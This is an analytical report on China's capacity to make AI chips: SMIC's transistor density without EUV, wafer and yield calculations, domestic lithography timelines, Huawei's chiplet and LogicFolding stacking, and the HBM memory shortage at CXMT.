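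Two years later Huawei released the Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified its process as SMIC's N+3 and found it much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Ahmad and Wagner then measured N+3's density and estimated what SMIC's next two processes could reach without EUV.

| SMIC process | Evidence | Million transistors per mm² | Comparable process |
|---|---|---|---|
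| N+2 | Kirin 9000s, 2023 | about 93 | 7 nm class |
| N+3 | Kirin 9030, 2025 | 113.4 | TSMC N6 (107.7) |
| N+4 | Estimate | 137.8 | TSMC N5 |
| N+5 | Estimate | 163.6 | Intel 18A, high-performance version |

The N+2 figure follows from the size of its basic circuit blocks, which take up 22% more area than those on N+3. SMIC shrank the blocks by using finer wires and changing the blocks' layout, for example by placing electrical contacts directly above the working part of the transistor.

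N+3's finest wires are closer together than the 36 nm wires in Intel's newest laptop chips, but Ahmad and Wagner themselves call that comparison cherry-picked. The Kirin 9030, which is made on N+3, performs about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million transistors per mm², twice the density of the Kirin 9030.

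Epoch AI expects N+4 to add about 20%, which matches the teardown estimate. SMIC would have to pattern more of the wiring in two rounds, because those wires would be at or below 36 nm, the limit for one round. Ahmad and Wagner think each of the necessary changes is plausible by itself, but that together they will make N+4 harder than N+3 was.

### What more wafers can replace

A chipmaker with a less dense process can make up for it by using more silicon:

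Wafers needed = transistors needed ÷ (usable wafer area × density × yield)

At equal yields, SMIC needs about two N+3 wafers (224 ÷ 113.4) to match the transistors on one N3P wafer. If its yield is half that of N3P, it needs about four. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a scenario in which SMIC doubles its wafer output, which would make up for the density gap but not for any gap in yield.

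SMIC doesn't seem far from such an expansion. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that it could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these estimates conservative, and the figures exclude the factories Huawei is building for itself. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group on government orders, so counting only SMIC's production lines may miss part of China's capacity.

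A rough calculation suggests that one standard 300 mm wafer could supply enough logic dies for 25 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, which together provide about 12.7 H100e. Each chip uses two 400 mm² logic dies, and a wafer has room for about 143 such dies. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of defects with a 137 mm² phone die that has a 70% yield. At the same defect density, 35% of the larger dies would work, or about 50 per wafer.

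If SMIC made 60,000 wafers a month for a year, all for the Ascend 950, it would produce enough dies for about 9 million H100e, before packaging losses. That is ten times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output and 40% of its estimate for Nvidia. SMIC also has to make phone processors and chips for other customers, but a tenth of its capacity would cover Huawei's present output. This supports the view that memory limits Huawei more than lithography does.

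To match Nvidia's 2026 output in this way, SMIC would need about 150,000 wafers a month, nearly twice its expected capacity in 2027. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to approach the equivalent of 100 million H100s in 2028, and matching that with the same Ascend design would take about 650,000 wafers a month. Huawei plans faster chips by then, but it expects most of the gain to come from putting more silicon in each package, which barely increases the compute per wafer.

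Making more wafers can't make up for lower energy efficiency. The energy a circuit uses each time it switches is roughly proportional to its capacitance times the square of its voltage. Halving the density makes the wires about 1.4 times as long, and their capacitance rises in proportion. At the same voltage, N+3 would therefore use about 40% more electricity than N3P for the same work. The actual difference is probably larger, because newer processes also run at lower voltages.

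Measurements of phone and laptop chips show a wider gap, though they also reflect differences in design. Ahmad and Wagner report that the fastest core in Apple's M1, a 2020 chip, does 57% more integer work than the fastest core in the Kirin 9030, with both using about 4.5 watts. Density explains little of this difference, because the M1 was made on TSMC's N5 process, which is only about a fifth denser than N+3. A forecaster should treat 40% as a minimum and use measured power figures for AI chips where they exist.

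### Going back to 14 nm or 28 nm

Older processes would matter most if China lost the use of its ASML machines. Tom's Hardware notes that China makes all its advanced chips with these machines, and the MATCH Act would stop companies from servicing them. China's first domestic immersion machines reportedly print 28 nm features in one exposure and need multipatterning for anything finer.

Nvidia's published specifications give a rough idea of how much worse AI chips made on such processes would be. The transistor densities below are averages over the whole die, so they are lower than analysts' figures for the process.

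| Chip | TSMC process | Million transistors per mm² | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 5 nm class | 98 | 989 | 700 W |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 66 | 312 | 400 W |
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm, a refined 16 nm | 26 | 125 | 300 W |
| M40 (2015) | 28 nm | 13 | No fast 16-bit mode | 250 W |

Matching the arithmetic speed of a million H100s would take 7.9 million V100s, which would draw 2.4 gigawatts instead of 0.7. Part of that difference comes from the V100's older design. Nvidia's P100, made on nearly the same process a year earlier, was only about a sixth as fast as the V100 at the same power because it lacked the V100's special units for multiplying matrices. If designers could move the H100's circuits to the older process unchanged, its lower transistor density alone would raise the number of dies needed to 3.8 million, each the same size as the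 H100's. Those dies would draw about 1.4 gigawatts, by the wire-length rule above.

At 28 nm, the number of large dies needed roughly doubles again, to between 7 and 15 million, and the power needed rises to between 1.9 and 3.3 gigawatts. These figures are optimistic because they assume that voltage does not increase from one process to the next.

Wafers alone don't rule this out, because older processes are cheaper and have fewer defects. The number of finished chips is a greater obstacle, since each needs packaging, memory and links to the others. A V100 has four HBM stacks, so 3.8 to 7.9 million similar chips would need 15 to 32 million stacks. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in total when they rushed to buy before the American ban. Moving to 14 nm would therefore ease the shortage of advanced lithography but make the shortage of memory much worse.

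Building national AI compute on the scale of millions of H100 equivalents (H100e) already becomes impractical at around 14 nm. Chips at 14 or 28 nm could still run small models or serve buyers who care more about a secure supply than about cost.

### China's own lithography machines

China's toolmakers plan to build about five immersion DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML deploys about 130 a year. The first Chinese machines will go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing, and nobody has disclosed their speed or alignment accuracy. Tom's Hardware reports that they use critical parts from Japan and that late deliveries of those parts have held back production.

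The EUV programme is at a much earlier stage. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers built it under false names and used parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). The team finished it in early 2025. The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but as of August 2026 it had not exposed a wafer.

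China's EUV light sources remain too weak for production. A group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production machines deliver about 600. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt source and said that 90% of it was Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts mass production of this source three to five years away. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* reports that China has also struggled to match the precision of the optics that Germany's Carl Zeiss supplies to ASML.

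Predictions for Chinese EUV range from 2028 to the end of the 2030s, partly because people are predicting different things. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) includes the view of the investment bank UBS.

| Who | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities, per Modern Diplomacy | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, per Modern Diplomacy | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
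| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, per Low and colleagues | "Pre-commercial" EUV machines | By 2030 |
| Epoch AI | Domestic advanced lithography | Probably after 2030 |
| UBS, per TrendForce | EUV machines | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Low and colleagues | Large-scale commercial use of EUV | 2037–2039 |

These dates conflict less than they seem to. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but commercial production began only in 2019. China could therefore have a pre-commercial machine in 2030 and still be many years from making AI chips with it in volume.

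Low and colleagues based their dates on ASML's history, counting 12 to 14 years from China's 2025 prototype. One company's experience is thin evidence, and they note that China might be faster because it already knows which approaches worked for ASML, has hired former ASML staff, and has state funding that doesn't depend on early profits. But its suppliers are weaker, and its chipmakers have less experience than TSMC, which worked closely with ASML to make EUV usable.

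Low and colleagues also applied the ASML comparison to immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips, and forecast large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s. A month later, news broke that such machines were already in production. These were five machines for testing, which falls short of large-scale commercial use, though ChinaTechNews' *Mid-2030s at the earliest* (2026) presented the news as an embarrassment for the forecast. UBS expects faster progress than Low and colleagues do, with high-volume production of immersion machines between 2028 and 2031. If SMIC uses many of them to make commercial chips before 2030, the ASML comparison will have proved too pessimistic for DUV and will deserve less weight for EUV.

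### Beaten predictions and a steady density gap

American Affairs published an argument that the chokepoint strategy has failed because China's government and companies responded so effectively. SMIC's record supports part of this. The company passed the 14 nm limit that American officials had set, made 7 nm phone chips in volume, and then slightly exceeded the density of a TSMC process that uses EUV. A forecast of Chinese AI compute that assumed SMIC would stop at 14 nm would have been badly wrong.

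China's position looks weaker when SMIC is compared with TSMC. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead in density over SMIC until 2030 as both companies advance. SMIC's record is consistent with that forecast, since it has exceeded predictions about what it could make but has not overtaken any company at the frontier.

In a compute forecast, the lack of EUV is therefore better modeled as a cost multiplier than as a ceiling. The multiplier is about two for wafers, assuming equal yields, and at least 1.4 for electricity. The wafer multiplier will grow if SMIC's yields fall as it adds patterning steps, and shrink if yields improve with practice.

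SMIC's delay behind TSMC can also grow while the density ratio between them stays constant. SMIC shipped 7 nm chips about four years after TSMC began making them. TSMC was producing N5 chips by 2020. SMIC's N+4 should have about the same density as N5, and Huawei's first AI chip on N+4 is likely to arrive in late 2028. Even if N+4 appears in phones a year or two earlier, SMIC will have reached that density six or seven years after TSMC.

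## Chiplets, larger packages and stacked chips

A factory that can't shrink its transistors can still fit more into one device by joining several dies side by side or stacking them. How much China gains from this depends first on how many of its dies work.

### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

Every wafer has defects, and a single one can ruin a die. If the defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is:

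Y = exp(−A·D)

Y is the yield, A is the die area and D is the average number of defects per unit area. Yield therefore falls exponentially with die area.

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone die with a 70% yield, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre (−ln 0.70 ÷ 1.37 cm²). The table uses the same defect density for larger dies on a 300 mm wafer.

| Die area | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Working silicon per wafer |
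|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (Kirin 9020) | 70% | 320 | 44,000 mm² |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35% | 50 | 20,000 mm² |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 18% | 14 | 9,500 mm² |
| 800 mm² (near the size limit) | 12% | 8 | 6,500 mm² |

Huawei's 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably moved to smaller dies to improve yield. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, but Huawei relies much more on SMIC for the 950. At the defect density in the table, one SMIC wafer would supply enough dies for seven 910Cs (5.6 H100e) or 25 Ascend 950s (12.7 H100e). The 950 is the weaker chip, but it more than doubles the compute from each wafer. Nearly all of that gain comes from yield, because the two chips are about equally fast per square millimetre of logic.

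These yields are illustrative and depend heavily on the yield assumed for the phone die. If that were 80%, the 800 mm² die would yield 27%. Real defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies intact. A common formula for clustered defects, Y = (1 + A·D/2)⁻², gives 22% for the 800 mm² die when fitted to the original phone-die yield. Designers can also add spare circuits to replace faulty ones.

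### What joining dies costs

Two 400 mm² dies contain as much silicon as one 800 mm² die. Each smaller die has a 35% chance of working, so the chance that both work is 0.35 × 0.35, or 12%, the same as the yield of the large die. Splitting a die therefore helps only because the factory can test the pieces and join the good ones, which lets it use 35% of the silicon it prints instead of 12%. TechInsights describes smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

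A chiplet needs interface circuits along its edges to exchange signals with neighbouring chiplets, and these circuits take up area that could hold arithmetic units. Signals between dies also travel further than signals within one, which takes more time and energy.

Packaging can also fail. A 910C has ten parts to attach (two logic dies and eight HBM stacks). If each attachment succeeded 98% of the time, 82% of packages would work. With 20 parts, 67% would. A failed package can waste good dies and scarce memory.

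The parts sit on the interposer, whose wires are much coarser than those on a logic die, so a factory can print it without EUV. The interposer is hard to make because of its size. Packaging firms measure interposers in reticles, where one reticle is the maximum size of a single die, about 850 mm². According to Epoch AI, TSMC plans to increase its interposers from 5.5 reticles in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028. The largest would have room for almost 12,000 mm² of logic, memory and other dies.

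### Huawei's plan for a fourfold gain

Huawei expects to double its chips' performance with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. Smaller transistors can supply little of this, because the 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950 and the 970 will probably move to one that is only 20% denser. Huawei therefore needs another factor of 3.3 (4 ÷ 1.2), and Epoch AI concludes that most of it must come from larger dies, more dies per package or both.

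If the whole factor came from extra silicon, the 970 would need about 2,700 mm² of logic, compared with 800 mm² in the 950. Huawei could reach that area with seven dies of 400 mm² or four of 665 mm². At the yields in the table, the seven small dies would take 14% of a wafer's output and the four large ones would take 28%, so Huawei has reason to add dies rather than enlarge them.

A larger package improves each chip because more of the data stays inside the package. It adds little to China's total compute, however, because one wafer would supply about seven Ascend 970s instead of 25 Ascend 950s. Compute per wafer would rise by only 20%, all of it from the denser process. If wafers are the limit, a forecaster who multiplies this year's number of chips by the speed of a future chip will therefore overestimate China's output.

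Even if Huawei meets its targets, the 970 will only come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived four years earlier.

### Hybrid bonding and LogicFolding

Memory makers join the dies in an HBM stack with tiny bumps of solder, which are too large and too far apart for splitting a logic circuit between two dies. Hybrid bonding joins the copper on the two dies directly:

1. The factory polishes two wafers, each with copper pads set in a layer of oxide.
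2. It aligns the wafers and presses them together.
3. It heats them slowly. The oxide layers bond, and the copper pads expand and fuse.

The number of connections equals the bonded area divided by the square of the pitch, which is the distance between the centres of neighbouring connections. Some of the most advanced logic chips on sale have a pitch of about 10 micrometres (µm), which allows about a million connections per 100 mm². *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (Tingbo He, 2026) reports a pitch of 1.5 µm and 50 million connections for Huawei's 2026 phone chip. Huawei already has a 2027 chip with a pitch of 1 µm.

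Tingbo He, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, introduced the company's LogicFolding method in May 2026. Huawei's engineers look for the longest and slowest wires in a block of circuits, then divide the block between two dies so that signals can take a short vertical route. This only works if the pads connecting the dies are close together. The chip's uppermost wires have a pitch of about 0.72 µm, and if the pads are much further apart than that, signals need extra wiring to reach them. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026) puts the practical limit on pad spacing at roughly three times the pitch of those wires, or about 2 µm.

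Huawei says the 2026 chip has 238 million transistors per mm², 54% more than the 155 million in its predecessor. The main cores of its central processor (CPU) use 41% less power for the same score on Huawei's own benchmark. The graphics processor (GPU) uses 58% less and the AI processor (NPU) 66% less.

Huawei's density figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one, so the gain requires a lot of extra silicon. The chip went on sale as the Kirin 9050 Pro in the Mate 90 Pro Max, which Huawei launched on 1 October (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*). Photographs in IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) show two dies of 120.65 mm² each, whereas a Kirin from the previous generation had a single die of 122 mm².

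Bonding whole wafers also pairs dies without first screening out the defective ones. At the defect density assumed above, 53% of the pairs would work, and each working chip would use 2.7 times as much wafer area as the older design. LogicFolding therefore puts more transistors into each chip but gets fewer transistors from each wafer.

The power savings come mainly from slower circuits. The power a circuit uses when it switches is:

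P = α·C·V²·f

Here α is the share of the circuit that switches in each cycle, C is the circuit's capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Huawei cut the NPU's frequency by 63% and its voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. Those changes alone would have reduced its power by 84%. Its power actually fell by 66% because the new NPU has more circuits, with four large cores instead of one large and two small.

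Tingbo He agrees that the lower voltage saved more than the shorter wires did. An AI chip designer could get much of this saving without stacking, by spreading the work over more dies and running them slowly.

A teardown also raises doubts about how much logic Huawei has stacked. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) describes a cross-section of the chip that a laboratory made for the video channel Geekerwan. The upper die does most of the computing and appears to use SMIC's N+3 process. The lower die, apparently made on the older N+2 process, holds cache (small, fast memory) and the chip's external connections. In the fastest CPU core, most of the arithmetic circuits sit directly above the caches that feed them. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, also asks how much of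 the stack is logic.

Huawei has shown that it can mass-produce logic on top of cache. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that this cut Huawei's lag behind Apple's phone chips from about four years to three, IT之家 reports. But a large gain in AI compute would need heavily used arithmetic circuits in both layers, which are harder to cool than logic on top of cache.

### From a phone chip to an AI chip

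Huawei plans to put LogicFolding into an AI chip, the Ascend 990, around 2030, and to improve the process on phone chips until then. It plans to increase density by about 5% a year to 292 million transistors per mm² in 2030, then to 400 million in 2031. Epoch AI points out that two layers can reach at most about 310 million, twice the density of a single layer. The 2031 jump may therefore depend on a third layer or denser circuits.

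Huawei describes the 2031 target as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process (Cao, 2026, *Can Huawei’s ‘chip queen’ help China beat the US tech blockade?*). The equivalence is only in density. Epoch AI expects the chip to be less power-efficient than a true 1.4 nm chip, with lower yields and higher costs.

Huawei's way of counting also makes its chips look denser. It gives 155 million transistors per square millimetre for the process that Ahmad and Wagner put at 113.4 million. If the two methods keep differing by the same factor, the 2031 target is about 290 million by Ahmad and Wagner's method. TSMC's N3P process already reaches about 224 million in a single layer.

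Yield falls sharply as the dies grow. If a factory bonds wafers without first selecting working dies, 49% of two-layer stacks work when each die is 137 mm², 12% at 400 mm² and under 2% at 800 mm². With three layers of 800 mm² dies, 0.2% work. These figures exclude failures in the bonding itself.

A factory can avoid pairing dies blindly by testing them first and bonding only the good ones. But machines that place single dies are accurate only to about a micrometre, according to Tingbo He, and Huawei's method needs better than half a micrometre. Huawei therefore bonds whole wafers and accepts the lower yield. It could also make small stacks and join them side by side. Matching the 950's 800 mm² of logic in each layer would take about six stacks of phone-chip size, which would add more links and attachments that can fail.

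Tingbo He reports a yield of about 100% thanks to spare connections, but this figure seems to be for the vertical connections, not finished chips. IT之家 notes that Huawei uses the folded chip only in its most expensive phones, which may mean that the yield of finished packages is still low.

Cooling will be harder too. A phone chip produces perhaps 10 watts over about 120 mm². An H100 draws up to 700 watts, about ten times as much per square millimetre of logic. In a stack, heat from the lower layer also has to pass through the upper one to escape.

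Tingbo He answers that a folded chip can run cooler, and the measurements support this when the chip does the same work as its predecessor. The NPU's power per unit of area fell by 73%. The signal processor's rose by 24% because its area shrank more than its power did, though Huawei says the 2027 version has corrected this. At full speed, however, the NPU, GPU and CPU produce more heat per unit of area than they did on the flat chip. AI data centres run their chips hard, so the full-speed results are the better guide to a folded Ascend.

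### Which bonding tools China can buy

Export controls leave most of the equipment for hybrid bonding alone. Epoch AI lists the main steps and suppliers:

| Step | Main suppliers | Under export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonding two wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding single dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic | No |
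| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Etching vertical holes through the silicon | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no |
| Filling the holes with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |

Huawei reached its 1.5 µm pitch with 40 nm-class tools, so bonding doesn't need the lithography that China lacks. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash chips, and Chinese packaging firms such as JCET have served foreign customers for decades.

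Epoch AI argues that the uncontrolled tools are enough for two layers, while the controlled ones will matter for improving yields and adding a third layer. The Kirin teardown weakens this distinction. Bùi reports about 80,000 copper-filled holes through the lower die, which take up about 8% of its usable area. So Huawei's suppliers can already etch and fill such holes in a two-layer chip, although a large AI chip would need more of them.

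Sales figures suggest that Chinese firms are buying bonding equipment while they can. Chinese customers provided 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. This is only indirect evidence about LogicFolding, because Besi's machines bond single dies and EV Group, which supplies wafer bonders, doesn't publish its accounts. China's Naura introduced a hybrid bonder in March 2026.

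### Stacking memory on older logic

Other Chinese designers bond memory, rather than more logic, to the logic die. The best-known advocate of this approach is Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. In late 2025 Wei argued that 14 nm logic joined to 18 nm DRAM could approach the performance of Nvidia's 4 nm chips, according to TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM Could Match* (2025). *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls* (Cao, 2026) reports that Wei also heads Dongfang Suanxin, a start-up founded in 2024 that made its first public statements in July 2026.

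In an ordinary AI chip, data enters the logic die through its edges. Doubling the length of the die's sides quadruples its area and computing power but only doubles the length of its edges. Stacking more logic on top widens this gap, because it adds computing power without lengthening the edges. Bonding memory to the face of the die avoids this limit. The memory can connect across the whole area, so its connections grow as fast as the computing power.

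Dongfang Suanxin's first chip, the DF1000, has ordinary DRAM bonded on top of a 14 nm logic layer. TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip, Claims Higher Memory Bandwidth* (2026) gives the company's specifications: 520 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 52.6% of the H100's speed, and 6.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, nearly twice the H100's. The company promised shipments by the end of 2026. It plans to double the speed with the DF2000 in the fourth quarter and again with the DF3000 in late 2027.

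These are claims on paper, not measurements on running models. The DF1000's claimed speed is plausible if its package is large. If the H100's circuits were made on Nvidia's old 12 nm process, it would take 3.8 dies to match one H100, and about two dies and roughly 740 watts to match the DF1000's claimed speed.

The DF1000's memory bandwidth could matter more than its computing speed, because a language model writes its answer one piece at a time and has to read its weights from memory again for each piece. A Dongfang Suanxin representative told the *National Business Daily* that chips may use only 20–30% of their computing power while writing an answer, because memory doesn't supply data fast enough. 朱 (2026), in *WAIC·现场*, compares the DF1000 with Nvidia's LPU, which keeps data in very fast memory on the logic die itself. The LPU has over 20 times the DF1000's bandwidth, but 256 LPUs together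 hold only 128 gigabytes, too little for the largest models. 朱 doesn't give the DF1000's memory capacity, so it is unclear how well the chip avoids the same problem.

Other companies are trying similar designs. One of them, 谦合益邦, had powered up a chip with four layers of DRAM by August 2026, according to 雷峰网's *谦合益邦打造全球首款4层3D DRAM存算一体芯片*.

The DF1000 would provide about as many H100e as an Ascend 950 without using HBM or 7 nm wafers. A forecaster would therefore have to add it as a separate design, limited by bonding capacity and the supply of 14 nm and DRAM wafers. TrendForce cites Wei as saying that stacking often lowers yields and that limited access to advanced processes remains the industry's fundamental constraint.

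### Whether packaging narrows the gap

Nvidia and TSMC can use all these techniques too, and they start from denser silicon. Nvidia's Feynman chip, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack logic made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. If both layers use that process, Epoch AI calculates a combined density of over 500 million transistors per mm², against about 137 million for the Ascend 970. Nvidia's density advantage would grow from about twofold to nearly fourfold. If the Ascend 990 stacked two full layers in 2030, that advantage would return to about twofold, provided that Nvidia had not increased its density further.

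Nvidia's lead per chip is even larger because its packages also hold more silicon. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects the ratio between the two companies' chips to reach about 17.5 in 2027. A forecaster who counts LogicFolding's gains for China but leaves out Nvidia's expected improvements will therefore predict that China catches up, which Huawei's own schedule doesn't support.

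A technique that both sides use can still narrow the gap if it eases a problem that is worse for one of them, as chiplets do. Replacing one 800 mm² die with two tested 400 mm² dies multiplies the usable share of silicon by exp(400·D), where D is the number of defects per mm². The factor is 2.8 at the defect density assumed for SMIC, but only 1.5 at a factory with 0.1 defects per square centimetre. Bonding memory to logic may also help China more at first, because Chinese designers are shorter of HBM than Nvidia is, but Nvidia's suppliers also have long-term plans for it.

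Huawei argues that transistor size no longer decides which system is better. Tingbo He says that moving data uses over 80% of the energy in a large AI cluster and that storing it accounts for over 70% of the system's cost. On this view, packaging, memory bandwidth and the links between chips now matter as much strategically as the most advanced manufacturing process once did. In *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, a TechInsights analysis, Hutcheson (2026) sees little new in Huawei's ideas.

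Huawei may well be right about where future gains will come from, but it would narrow the gap only by improving its systems faster than Nvidia does. According to Epoch AI, Huawei is arguably most competitive in large systems and networking.

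## Memory: the input that binds now, and its substitutes

Larger packages and stacked dies raise an AI chip's peak arithmetic speed, but the chip reaches that speed only if its memory delivers data quickly enough. Whether the memory is fast enough depends on the workload.

### Why writing an answer needs fast memory

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model first processes the user's prompt, a stage that engineers call prefill. It then writes its answer one token at a time, which they call decode. At each step the chip reads the model's weights from memory and does arithmetic with them, and the slower of the two sets the pace:

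Time per step ≈ the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth)

Suppose a model has 80 billion weights of one byte each and uses all of them for every token, with two operations per weight. Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT chips both do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but the 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s) and the 950DT's delivers 4 TB/s.

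| Work | Arithmetic, either chip | Reading weights, 950PR | Reading weights, 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing a 10,000-token prompt | 1.6 s | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |
| Writing one token | 0.00016 s | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |

A chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, so it reads the weights once and spends nearly all its time on arithmetic. The 950DT and the 950PR therefore both take 1.6 seconds to process the prompt. To generate the output, a chip has to read all 80 gigabytes (GB) of weights again for each token. The 950DT can generate 50 tokens per second and the 950PR 20, and the arithmetic units in both are idle more than 99% of the time during this step.

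A data centre can use that idle time by answering many users at once, because reading the weights once produces a token for each of them. The 950DT needs about 125 simultaneous users before arithmetic becomes the limit, and the 950PR needs about 313. But the chip also has to store intermediate results for each conversation and read them separately. After loading the weights, a 950PR with 128 GB has only 0.15 GB left for each of 313 users, which a long conversation can exceed.

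Most training resembles prefill, since the text already exists and the chip can process many tokens together. Reinforcement learning differs because the model must first write many trial answers, and it then learns from the ones that score well. This is one reason Patel and colleagues judged slower kinds of memory unsuitable for leading models.

### How the bottleneck moved from logic to memory

Huawei's first difficulty was getting enough logic dies. SMIC struggled to start volume production, so Huawei relied on dies it had obtained from TSMC. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would soon have more than enough capacity and that HBM would become the bottleneck. They pointed out that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax controls on HBM but had not asked for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

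Foreign HBM had delayed the shortage. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, between the announcement of the US ban and its compliance deadline, which was more than half of the stockpile of 13 million. According to Epoch AI, most of the Samsung stacks were HBM2E, an older generation, with 16 GB each. They fit Huawei's 910C, but the newer 950DT needs faster stacks of at least 24 GB, so what remains of the stockpile can't supply it.

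Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out around the end of 2025. They thought that without more of it, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI now expects the stockpile to last into 2026 and Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, but only half of them with HBM. Patel and colleagues' forecast looks about right for chips with HBM but too low for the total, because Huawei designed a chip that doesn't use HBM.

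Prices also suggest that fast memory is scarce. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a Shenzhen broker who said that the price in China of one unit of HBM3E, two generations newer than HBM2E, had risen in a year from several hundred dollars to about $4,000. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, up 20–50% in two months, according to *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026). If the broker's unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000 at his price.

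### CXMT's expansion and its yields

China's replacement for the stockpile has to come mainly from CXMT. The most widely used forecast of its output comes from SemiAnalysis, where Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate how many wafers it will start each month:

| End of year | HBM wafers a month | All DRAM wafers a month | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
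| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

CXMT has the factories to make more HBM, but it earns more from ordinary DRAM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM supplies more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and high prices gave the company an operating margin of about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. CXMT's listing prospectus allocates 29.5 billion yuan to new investment and doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues therefore built government pressure into their forecast. If Beijing pushes less than they expect, CXMT may convert fewer lines to HBM even as its technology improves.

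HBM is also harder to make than ordinary DRAM. Its dies are larger, and the factory has to thin, stack and connect them without cracking or warping them. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's dies pass testing and that 70% of the stacks built from them work, which gives an overall yield of about 25%. They base these figures on eight-die stacks of HBM3, the generation between HBM2E and HBM3E. If each layer is equally likely to fail, 59% (0.70^1.5) of twelve-die stacks would work, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%.

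CXMT has since moved to the newer generation, HBM3E, and was making small quantities of it by the end of August 2026, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) put its yield at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and said limited production would begin within two months. Wang and colleagues had expected HBM3E to be harder to make than HBM3, so a similar yield on it is slightly better than they forecast. However, one of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3.

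At these yields, CXMT gets roughly a third as many usable stacks as SK Hynix from the same number of dies. Forecasters who compare the two companies by wafers will therefore overestimate CXMT's share of the HBM supply. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have 12% of the world's HBM wafers in 2028, but its share of working HBM will be smaller unless its yields catch up.

*China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026. It adds that Huawei ships HBM under its own name without saying who makes it. This casts doubt on Epoch AI's estimate that CXMT and XMC will supply enough HBM for 240,000 950DTs in 2026. Without those chips, Huawei's output for the year would fall by 14%, from 880,000 to about 760,000 H100e.

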